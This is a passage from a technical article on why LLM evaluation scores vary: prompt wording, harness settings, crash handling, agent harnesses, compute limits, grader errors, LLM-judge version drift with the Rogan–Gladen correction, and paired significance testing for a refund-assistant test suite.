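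A single fixed seed has the same weakness. The engineers can partly avoid it by running each case with, say, ten fixed seeds, which gives them ten different conversations, all of them reproducible. SGLang recommends using different seeds for this purpose, mainly to people who train models.

Even a deterministic system can give different answers when the wording of a request changes slightly. "I'd like to return my tablet" and "Can I return my tablet?" mean the same thing, but if the model rates two answers almost equally, the wording can determine which one it gives. Masoudian and colleagues cite an extreme case from Sclar and colleagues (2024), who changed only details such as spacing, capital letters and separators in prompts. Accuracy differed by up to about 80 percentage points on some benchmarks.

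The shop makes this kind of change whenever it edits the system prompt. Suppose each refund case has a 95% chance of passing under any sensible wording of the instructions. Even on a deterministic server, two equally good prompts would produce different verdicts on about 19 of the 200 cases (200 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Those differences would reappear on every rerun, so an engineer could easily mistake them for proof that one prompt was better.

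## How harness and environment choices change the score

A change to the evaluation harness can move the score even when the shop's assistant stays the same. The harness's developer must choose how to present each question, how much the model may write, how to find the answer in the text and what to do when a run crashes. Published scores seldom come with a full account of these choices. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and recorded nine settings for each. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of these 72 settings.

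### Prompt format and output limits

The audit covered ten models and 48,662 questions, and the researchers changed one setting at a time where they could. The instructions in one benchmark, CyberMetric, include a placeholder that shows the answer format, and four of the models mishandled it. Two returned mostly empty outputs, one copied the placeholder, and one kept writing instructions instead of answering. The worst affected model scored 90.9 points below comparable models. When the researchers removed the placeholder, all four gave valid answers.

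Most format changes affect scores far less. In *dQwen3.5*, Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) tested several small models on short programming problems and replaced the markers around each solution with ordinary code-block marks. The smallest models' scores rose by 1.2 to 6.2 points. The largest models, with about 7 billion parameters, had scores that changed by at most 3.2 points, and some fell.

Limits on the output can distort scores more. RedSage-Bench stops the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the harness cut it off before it answered. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish and removed the reasoning before grading, Qwen3.6's score rose by 85.9 points. Another benchmark, SecEval, allows five tokens per answer, enough for a single letter. But the Azure service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so every request failed and the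 harness graded the error messages. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because a few of those messages happened to contain the right letter. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

An engineer would probably investigate a strong model that scored 0.3%. A limit that cut off only the longest replies would be harder to notice. If it caused six of the shop's 200 refund cases to fail, the score would drop by three percentage points, and the engineer would probably blame the new prompt.

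### From an answer to a verdict

A model might answer a multiple-choice question with "B and C are both defensible, though B fits slightly better" when the right answer is B. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) works out how three public harnesses would grade a hedged answer on GPQA, a set of science questions.

| Harness | What it grades | Verdict on the hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
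| simple-evals (OpenAI) | The written answer, which it searches for a fixed pattern | Wrong, because the pattern doesn't appear |
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | The probability the model gives to each option, without any written answer | Probably correct, if the model rates B highest |
| lighteval (Hugging Face) | The model's response, with an empty response counted as wrong | Wrong |

Masters and colleagues reached these verdicts by reading the code, and two of the three verdicts agree. They explain the lighteval verdict only for empty responses, which lighteval returns when a provider blocks a request or keeps failing, so it is less clear why a hedged answer would fail there. The contrast between the other two harnesses is better supported because they measure different things.

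A harness that scores by probability gives each option *a* the sum

score(*a*) = Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | question, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁)

over its tokens and picks the option with the highest total. Every token adds a negative number, so long options are at a disadvantage unless the harness also divides by length. This method shows which option the model favours, while generated text shows what a user would read. The shop's customers read text, so for refunds the engineers should grade text.

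The two methods can disagree widely. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when the harness graded its written answers and 86.6% when it compared probabilities. Qwen3.6 did better on written answers, scoring 85.9% compared with 59.2% for probabilities. These were extreme cases, though. The median gap was 2.8 points among the eight models that Berriche and colleagues list as affected.

Harnesses that grade written text also need a rule for what counts as a match. The same outputs from the cybersecurity model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when they had to equal the answer key exactly, and 80.0% when they only had to begin with the right answer. Again the median effect was small, at 1.3 points. The shop could make a similar mistake with a grader that searches replies for the words "gift card". It would fail an assistant that offered to refund "the card you paid with", which means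 the same thing for this customer.

Two harnesses can use the same name for different tests. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and by 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. They point out that the packages scored different things. On TruthfulQA, for instance, lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, while Inspect compared the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and so on).

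### Long inputs and crashed runs

When a question exceeds a model's maximum input length, lm-evaluation-harness and lighteval drop the beginning of the text and grade the answer as if the model had received all of it. Masters and colleagues found that both log a warning, but neither includes a count of shortened inputs in its results. If a harness shortened a long refund conversation this way, it would first remove the system prompt, which contains the refund policy, and then fail the assistant for breaking a policy it hadn't received.

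The score also depends on whether crashes are counted. Suppose 10 of the shop's 200 cases crash and the assistant passes 180 of the other 190. The score is 90% if crashes count as failures and 94.7% if the harness leaves them out. Leaving them out can make a worse assistant look better. If a new version crashes on difficult cases that the old version failed, those cases drop out of the total and the percentage goes up.

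In April 2026 Masters and colleagues checked how 50 public code repositories for training and evaluating models treat failed or skipped runs. None reported the number of such runs next to the main score. The researchers chose the repositories by category rather than at random, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field, and they are promoting their own format for recording runs. But they tie each finding to specific lines of code. For example, when a run of the coding agent SWE-agent crashes or exceeds its cost limit, the software deletes that problem from the file it submits for grading. The official harness for the same benchmark counts a test that times out as a failure.

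The way a harness counts missing answers usually has a modest effect on the score. Two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, used the same version of GPT-4o with different agent harnesses. One was missing solutions to 50 problems and the other to four. The gap between their scores was 15.6 points when missing solutions counted as failures and 13.3 when they didn't. The effect can be much larger, as in one cybersecurity task that leaves out answers it can't parse. Gemma-4 gave two parseable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions would have given 0.2%. Berriche and colleagues measured 70.9% with a better way of reading the answers and standard settings throughout.

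How the shop should treat a crash depends on its cause. If the assistant gets stuck in a loop until time runs out, the crash should count as a failure, because a customer would have the same problem. If the test database was down, the engineers should rerun the case. Either way, they need to see the number of crashes beside the score to know there is something to investigate.

### The agent harness

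*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when leading models of similar ability attempt long tasks, the agent harness often affects the score more than the model does. One of its main examples comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-based project that runs many models on the same benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with HAL's general-purpose agent. The same switch lowered GPT-5's score from 46% to 12% and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points.

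These gaps show how much a poorly suited harness can lower a score. SWE-agent was designed for software problems and the HAL agent was not, so the gaps are weaker evidence about the choice between two good coding harnesses. SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, provides a closer comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them with the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. With the standard harness, the six leading models were all within 4.9 points of each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the harness made about twice as much difference as the model. But they compare six models in one harness with one model in two harnesses, and the second harness came from the company that trained the model. The other five models might have gained as much from Claude Code, or much less.

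Claude Opus 4.5's score rose even more on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. It went from 42% to 95% after corrections, with no change to the model. According to Anthropic, the grader had rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. A less restrictive agent harness also contributed to the higher score.

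HAL's figures help to separate these causes. Its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives 42.22% with CORE-Agent, the harness HAL had used, and its page *Claude Code* gives 77.78% for the same model with Claude Code. If the 77.78% came from the original grader, the change of harness added about 36 points and the other corrections about 17. The split might be different if the corrections were made first, but nobody has reported what they would have added with CORE-Agent. The Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run $169, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain.

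HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page credits the new run to Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which sells both the model and the harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the leaderboard's developers spent three days validating the results before accepting them. Until then, anyone reading the leaderboard would have concluded that the model failed more than half of the tasks.

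### Memory, processors and time limits

The memory and processing power available to an agent that writes and runs code can affect its score. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but also treated it as a strict maximum, so it shut down any task that exceeded its memory limit even for a moment. The leaderboard's system allows tasks to exceed the limit briefly.

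Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes running the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict maximum (1x) to no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
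| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. This had little effect on the score because most of the agents that crashed were not heading toward a correct solution anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents that could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and with a tight limit they run out of memory during the installation. Other models write the calculation themselves with Python's built-in tools and need far less memory.

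The limit therefore changes what the benchmark measures, since a tight limit rewards economical solutions and a generous one rewards agents that make good use of a large machine. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount and a higher maximum for each task, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it considers a maximum of 3x reasonable. The first tripling may still have had an effect, because the p-value of 0.40 means only that the experiment couldn't distinguish a gain of about two points from chance.

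The turning point will differ for other tasks. Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because these problems need less memory. Anthropic found the same pattern in several Claude models but has not rigorously tested other developers' models.

Time limits can matter too. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but it hasn't measured the effect. If the shop allowed two minutes per refund conversation, slow responses at a busy hour could cause failures in cases that would pass at night. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the set-ups are known to match.

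### Whether the ranking changes

A harness that lowers every model's score by ten points doesn't change how the models compare. Li and colleagues tested how often the choice of configuration does change the comparison. They ran three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and excessive refusal. On four of the benchmarks they used 48 configurations. They graded written answers in 36 of these, which combined four prompt templates, three sampling settings and three numbers of worked examples. They used probability scoring in the other 12, which varied only the templates and the number of examples. The fifth benchmark allowed only those 12.

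For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which model A led (*N*₊) and those in which model B led (*N*₋), and calculated

ρ = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / |*C*|

where |*C*| is the number of configurations. If ρ is above zero, an evaluator can get either verdict by choosing the settings. Every benchmark had at least one pair like this. On XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, all six possible orders of the three models appeared.

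These results show that reversals are possible, which is all Li and colleagues claim. The models were similar in size, the researchers had compressed them to run on consumer hardware, and each benchmark had fewer than 300 questions. A lead of one question counted as a verdict. Some of the settings were also unusual for these benchmarks, although five of the six orders on XSTest remained when those settings were excluded.

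The cybersecurity audit found reversals among more varied models. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the nine settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark, while GPT-5.4 never moved by more than one. But much of the movement came from repairing faults. Gemma-4, whose scores had been lowered by the placeholder and by strict answer extraction, rose on all eight benchmarks.

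*InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of harness can have little effect on the score. It tested all 45 combinations of nine models and five agent harnesses on the same 150 tasks. In each task, the agent had to sort a few dozen notes, issue reports or design documents into folders, and the score measured how closely the folders matched the original structure. Averaged over the models, each harness raised or lowered the score by less than one point, while the best and worst models were 27.2 points apart.

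The individual results show few effects that cancel out in the averages. For seven of the nine models, scores with the best and worst harness differed by at most 2.3 points. For the two weakest models, the differences were 3.4 and 5.3 points. Only two of the 36 pairs of models changed order from one harness to another, and the models in each of those pairs had similar average scores. Random variation could account for some of these differences. Three identical runs of one combination differed by up to 0.4 points overall, although a typical task's score changed by 5.9 points between runs.

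The pattern also holds among models of similar ability, which matters because Zhang and colleagues could reply that their argument applies only to such models. Four of the models had averages between 64.8 and 71.5, and changing the harness changed each one's score by at most 2.3 points.

The tasks and the grading probably explain much of the difference from the other studies. Sorting a few dozen short files requires little more than reading, searching and moving them, which all five harnesses support. It needs no large software packages and little memory. Ou and colleagues also checked the finished folders outside the agent and applied the same scoring code to every combination, so answer extraction could not differ between them. The cybersecurity audit, by contrast, found its largest effects where a model's output didn't fit the format the harness required.

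For the shop, this suggests that the choice of harness matters most when the harness restricts something the assistant needs, or when two versions are only a few points apart. Checking the database avoids many of the problems with reading answers from text. To compare two models, Zhang and colleagues recommend either running both in one disclosed harness or testing every combination of model and harness. Using one harness gives a ranking that is valid for that harness, while testing every combination shows whether the ranking depends on the harness. If the shop has already settled on the agent harness its customers use, running both models in that harness is enough and requires fewer runs.

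### Finding the cause of a changed score

If the shop upgrades its evaluation harness and the refund score falls from 97% to 92%, the engineers should first check that both runs used the same cases and had similar numbers of crashed, shortened and unreadable results. A mismatch in the cases is easy to miss. Xue and colleagues compared 18 of their own measurements with other developers' published scores for the same models. The median gap was about two points, but one of their scores was 13.5 points below the published figure. The published score came from a 378-problem version of the test, and theirs came from a 500-problem version.

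The engineers can then regrade the stored outputs, the same check they would use for evaluation drift. Berriche and colleagues call this rescoring and contrast it with regenerating, in which the model produces new outputs after a change to an earlier setting, such as the prompt or the token limit. With stored outputs from both runs and both versions of the grader, the shop can fill in four scores without calling the assistant again. The results might look like this:

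| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from the old harness | 97% | 95% |
| Outputs from the new harness | 94% | 92% |

Here the new grader lowers the score by two points and the new outputs lower it by three. If the last score were 88% instead, each change would be increasing the drop caused by the other. Berriche and colleagues describe a task where this could easily happen, because the grader reads only the last line of each response. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can lead the model to name the right answer earlier and leave it out of the last line. Scores on this task differed by up to 40 points between prompting styles.

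To explain the three points that come from the outputs, the engineers have to generate new outputs. They can start from the new harness and restore one old setting at a time, such as the token limit, the time limit or the order of the tool descriptions. Results vary randomly between runs, so they need several trials per case before they attribute a small recovery to a setting. If no single setting restores the score, two of them may be acting together, and the engineers can instead start from the old harness and add the new settings one by one.

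Rescoring can also show how much a result depends on the definition of success. Masters and colleagues regraded stored outputs from several benchmarks under alternative rules. Scores changed by at most one point on GPQA and on a set of short programming problems. On τ-bench, which the refund suite is modelled on, the score changed by 16.9 points depending on whether the grader compared the final database or the agent's tool calls, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places. On a benchmark of data-science competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% when passing meant beating the median entry and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. The difference between those two rates doesn't measure reliability, because a gold medal requires a higher level of achievement.

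Rescoring old runs depends on what the harness has saved. If the shop keeps only final scores, it can't rescore anything, and if it keeps only the text of each conversation, it can't apply a new database check. It needs the full transcript, the final state of the database, a record of how each run ended, and the exact settings and grader version. Even then, if the harness stopped a model at the first line break, no later change to the grader can recover what the model would have written next.

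## How graders vary and drift

With full transcripts, the shop can regrade old runs at any time, but the new verdicts are only as good as the grader. Code, people and LLM judges can check different parts of the refund case, and they make different kinds of mistakes.

| Grader | What it can check in the refund case | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the refund went to the gift card, and whether the assistant looked up the customer first | Repeats the same mistake on every run if the expected result is wrong or too narrow |
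| Person | Whether a customer would understand the explanation, and whether the case itself is fair | Works slowly, disagrees with other people, and can change standards partway through |
| LLM judge | Whether the customer agreed, and whether the stated reason was right, over thousands of transcripts | Can accept a false claim of success, give different verdicts on the same transcript, and change with the model version |

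In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026), three experts audited 496 transcripts from four benchmarks of tool use and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). The disagreement rates were 9.8% and 20.0% on the two benchmarks that grade mainly with code, and 13.5% and 30.5% on the two that use an LLM judge. The tasks also differed, so these figures don't show which kind of grader is better, but grading with code clearly doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

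One customer in the audit asked an agent to cancel two flight bookings and give the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed the reply because it didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Another customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without filing anything. The agent still passed because the expected database was the same as the starting one. Once engineers find such an error, they can remove it with a single repair.

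The experts needed about 11 minutes per transcript, so grading the shop's 200 cases by hand would take about 36 hours at that rate. How closely graders agree depends on the task and their training. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), pairs of trained raters who scored the same school essays differed in average strictness by only about 1% of the scale. Reviewers of research papers are much less consistent. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) examined 36,464 submissions to a machine-learning conference and found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two.

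Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend using code to grade whatever it can check and an LLM judge only for the rest. The judge should not be able to overrule a failed code check. The refund case already works this way. On their own benchmark, this design agreed with experts on 401 of 420 transcripts, and the other 19 were good runs that it failed. This result is encouraging, though they designed both the tasks and the grader.

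### Twenty-three runs of one test

LiveMCPBench, one of the audited benchmarks, has 95 tasks and an LLM judge. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran it 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

For each task, the judge reads the text and writes a list of key points that a good run should cover. It then grades the transcript against that list. People had already written out steps for these tasks, but the judge uses them only if it fails to produce its own list. The judge can therefore grade the same behaviour against a strict list on one run and a lenient one on the next. The default judge is also a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, rather than the stronger one the benchmark's creators recommend.

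The agent also started over on every run, so some of the spread comes from the agent. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not separate the two sources. That would require grading the same transcripts repeatedly, first with fixed lists and then with new ones. Still, the spread is surprisingly large. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of passing on every run, the pass rate would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points across runs, and less if some tasks were reliably easy or hard. Either few tasks got a stable verdict, or something raised or lowered results across whole runs.

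Guo's reruns isolate variation in the judge better because the graded papers stayed the same. Four models each reviewed 22 to 24 papers twice, and between one and five papers switched between acceptance and rejection. Averaging several verdicts reduces this noise but doesn't remove consistent bias, such as that of the strictest judge in Sunkavalli's study, which scored essays 189 points below the human reference on a 1,000-point scale.

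### When people change their standards

An LLM judge must be checked against human verdicts, and those can drift too. Suppose an engineer grades how well the assistant explains the Mastercard rule. At first, she passes any reply that says the refund must go to the gift card. After 40 transcripts, she reads one that explains why, and realises that customers need the reason. From then on, she fails replies that leave it out, although she passed several like them earlier.

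In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues studied practitioners building graders for model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading, which the paper calls criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. A team therefore can't expect to write a complete rubric before it reads any transcripts.

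LiveMCPBench has an automated version of the problem, though the judge's list there simply varies. The engineer may be learning something, and her change could well be an improvement. Still, if the shop calibrates a judge on her labels as they stand, the judge will be fitted to two different standards. She should write down the new rule and review the first 40 transcripts against it. A few duplicates hidden among later batches would show whether her standard has changed again.

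### When a newer judge takes over

Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks that use LLM judges to rate replies to people seeking mental-health support. For one of them, MentalChat16K, the providers had withdrawn both original judges. The replacements, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave lower scores on nearly every measure, especially empathy and active listening, though the questions and grading prompts stayed the same.

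Newer judges may be stricter, but the fall could also come partly from different replies or settings. Sprigler and colleagues attribute it to the judges and describe the graded replies as identical. However, they list settings for producing the replies and mention six of 2,000 that failed to generate, which suggests that they produced the replies again. They also raised the output limit for one of the judges.

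On a second benchmark, MentalBench, Sprigler and colleagues could still use one of the original judges, GPT-4o. When the model that wrote the replies was also unchanged, the scores were almost identical to the published ones, so the grading procedure was reproducible. But scores for three open models shifted, in some cases by more than a point on a five-point scale. Sprigler and colleagues suspect that the original study used different versions of those models. They asked the original team but got no answer, so the cause is unknown.

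Guo's comparison is better controlled, since each pair of judges reviewed the same papers. The share of papers rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus on 183 randomly chosen submissions, and by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 submissions. Telling the Opus judges that about 30% of papers are accepted did not help; the gap was still 79 points on a smaller sample. Much of the change came from the written critiques. After Guo had them rewritten in neutral language, the later Opus critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version.

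Newer versions of a judge can also be more lenient. Sunkavalli tested five version changes on the same essays, and three made the judge stricter and two more lenient, with shifts of 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that a new version of Mistral Small wrote specific comments on each of 300 research proposals but gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its average score moved towards leniency, but that average doesn't reveal that the judge could no longer distinguish between most of the proposals.

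### A decline that the score doesn't show

A more lenient judge can cancel out a real decline. Suppose 90% of the refund assistant's answers are good in March and 84% in June. The March judge passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. By June the shop has switched to a judge that passes 98% of good answers and 25% of bad ones. The reported scores are

March: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 10% = 86.5%

June: 0.84 × 98% + 0.16 × 25% = 86.3%

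The dashboard shows a change of 0.2 points, although the share of bad answers has risen from 10% to 16%. Grading both sets of answers with both judges exposes the problem:

| | March judge | June judge |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| June answers | 81.4% | 86.3% |

Scores fell clearly under both judges, by 5.1 points under one and 4.4 under the other. The shop missed the drop because it compared the top left figure with the bottom right one.

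### Correcting the score

If the shop knows how often a judge passes good and bad answers, it can work back to the true rate. Let *t* be the true share of good answers, *g* the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *f* the share of bad answers that it passes. The reported rate *r* is then

*r* = *g* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*) = *f* + (*g* − *f*) × *t*

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *g* − *f* gives

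*t* = (*r* − *f*) / (*g* − *f*)

or, in words, true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) / (good-pass rate − false-pass rate). For June, this is (86.3 − 25) / (98 − 25), or 84%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges, with *g* and *f* estimated from a set of outputs that people have labelled.

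Those estimates can be too rough to use. If the labelled outputs are separate from the graded ones, a condition set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the uncertainty is approximately

Var(*t*) ≈ [Var(*r*) + *t*² Var(*g*) + (1 − *t*)² Var(*f*)] / (*g* − *f*)²

Suppose the shop labels 100 June answers and finds 84 good and 16 bad. With only 16 bad answers, the false-pass rate of 25% has a standard error of about 11 points. If the shop applies the correction to 200 other answers, the 95% margin around the corrected score is about nine points either way, so the shop can't distinguish 84% from 90%. Even if the shop knew *g* and *f* exactly, the margin would be about 6.5 points, because 200 answers is a small sample.

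The denominator, which is the difference between the judge's pass rates on good and bad answers, matters most. If a judge passes 80% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, every one-point error in the reported rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. If it passes both at the same rate, the formula divides by zero, and the judge's verdicts contain no information about quality. A corrected rate below 0% or above 100% is a sign that the inputs are wrong or too noisy.

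The correction also fails when the judge's error rates differ between the systems the shop wants to compare. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that sharing one calibration between models can bias the comparison. Suppose a new assistant's bad answers are more persuasive, and the June judge passes 40% of them instead of 25%. The old calibration would then turn a true rate of 84% into 87.3%. The shop therefore needs labelled outputs from both assistants.

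### Changing judges safely

The easiest precaution is to keep everything about the judge the same, including its exact model version, prompt, settings and rubric. For the refund case, the rubric should state which reasons for refusing the Mastercard count as correct. Anthropic advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate judge for each quality. Sunkavalli tested a similar approach on six inexpensive models and found that scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the tendency of one general impression to influence all the scores.

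The shop also needs a calibration set, a collection of outputs with human verdicts. The assistant passes nearly every case, so a random sample would contain few failures, and the engineers should deliberately add bad answers that resemble the mistakes the assistant makes now. A second person should label some of the set to measure how closely people agree.

Raw agreement with those labels can be misleading. On the June answers, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

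κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the judge would reach if it gave the same number of passes at random. A judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. But kappa alone would not have shown the shop that its judge had become more lenient with bad answers. On the June answers, the March judge passes a tenth of the bad ones and agrees with people 94.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. The June judge passes a quarter of the bad ones, yet it agrees with people 94.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The shop has to track the pass rates for good and bad answers separately.

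Before a team switches judges, it should run both on the calibration set and regrade the old outputs with the new judge. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls on 48 items, and the remedy depends on the fault it finds. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient overall, the team can convert its scores to the old scale. If the new judge puts the items in a different order, no conversion will restore the old order, so the team should regrade everything or keep the old judge. If the new judge gives most items the same score, the team shouldn't use it.

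Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds for these decisions after seeing much of their data, and have since tried them on two more pairs of models. One pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, disagreed about whether a proposal cleared a cut-off in 33% of cases. Converting the scores reduced this to 19%, which is still high.

How many items to regrade, and how often, should depend on the smallest shift that matters. Regrading 20 fixed essays would usually have caught four of the five version changes in Sunkavalli's study, but catching the smallest would have taken about 100. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a monitoring system that regrades human-labelled examples at regular intervals. With 200 examples and frequent regrading, the system detected a slightly more lenient judge in all 60 simulations. With 50 examples and a quarter as many checks, it detected the judge in only four.

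### Can a fixed judge become outdated?

A team that never changes its judge may keep passing faults that a newer judge would catch. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the newer Qwen and Gemma judges separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than their predecessors. In Guo's study, the later Opus version wrote longer critiques, but another model checked them against 30 of the papers and found support in the text for 83% of the weaknesses, close to the 87% for the earlier version.

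But a judge that finds more faults doesn't necessarily reach a better verdict. On Guo's main sample of 24 papers, the earlier Opus rated 82% acceptable and the later one 12%, while 31% of the human reviews were favourable. A team that adopted either judge without checking it against people would have had a badly placed threshold.

Often the team has no choice about when to switch. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, and a provider cut off one of Sunkavalli's judges mid-study. Running an open model on the shop's own servers would avoid sudden withdrawal, although the model might be a weaker judge. Otherwise, the shop should prepare a successor while the old judge still works, so it can run both on the same outputs. It then needs to keep the same judge only until each comparison is finished. When it upgrades, it can regrade the earlier outputs with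 the new judge and start a new baseline.

The human labels will also need revision. If the shop begins to allow refunds as store credit, a judge that applies the new policy correctly will disagree with labels written under the old one, and the disagreement will look like judge drift. Li acknowledges this limit and suggests refreshing the labelled set periodically. The engineers should relabel the affected cases, save the result as a new version, and regrade earlier outputs only where the new policy is a fair standard for them, since an assistant that refused store credit in March, before the change, was following the policy it had.

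## Telling a regression from noise

With the harness, backend and judge fixed, the shop runs its 200 refund cases once with the old system prompt and once with a new one. The old version passes 180 cases and the new one 172. The new prompt may be worse, or the two runs may have differed by chance. To tell which, the engineers need to know how much the score varies when nothing has got worse.

### Two sources of noise

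Prediction noise is the variation in a score that arises because the assistant can answer the same case differently on different trials. Data noise comes from the choice of cases, since another, equally good set of 200 would have given a different score. It still affects the score when the shop uses only one set, because those cases are a sample of what thousands of future customers might ask.

Suppose case *i* has a probability *p*ᵢ of passing, and the average of these probabilities over *N* cases is *p̄*. One trial on a randomly chosen case then passes with probability *p̄*, so its variance is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). This splits exactly into two parts:

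*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The first part equals the average of *p*ᵢ² minus *p̄*², and the second equals *p̄* minus the average of *p*ᵢ². When they are added, the average of *p*ᵢ² cancels out. With *K* trials per case, the standard error of the score, which is its typical distance from the true value, is

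SE = √[(data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*]

Repeated trials therefore reduce only the prediction part of the error, while extra cases reduce both parts. Suppose 160 of the shop's cases always pass and 40 pass half the time. The average is 90%, the data variance is 0.04 and the prediction variance is 0.05. One trial per case gives a standard error of 2.1 points and five trials give 1.6, but more trials can't bring it below 1.4. If 180 cases always passed and 20 always failed, the average would again be 90%, but repeating the trials would not reduce the standard error.

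### Comparing case by case

The simplest comparison treats the two runs as independent samples and combines their standard errors:

√(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.86 × 0.14/200) = 3.2 points

Dividing the four-point drop by 3.2 gives a *z*-score of about 1.2. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens 5% of the time if there is no real difference.

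This calculation ignores the fact that both versions faced the same cases. A paired comparison looks at the cases one by one.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 167 | 13 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 15 |

Thirteen cases broke and five were fixed. Let *d*ᵢ be −1 for a case that broke, +1 for one that was fixed and 0 for the rest. The paired standard error is

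SE = √(Var(*d*)/*N*), where Var(*d*) = (13 + 5)/200 − (8/200)² = 0.088

or 2.1 points, which gives a *z*-score of about 1.9. The standard error is smaller because a case that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction. In general, Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*), and the unpaired formula leaves out the last term.

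The exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test, needs no standard error. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 changed cases would be as likely to be a break as a fix. The *p*-value is therefore the chance that at least 13 of 18 coin tosses land on the same side, which is 2 × 12,616/262,144, or about 0.10.

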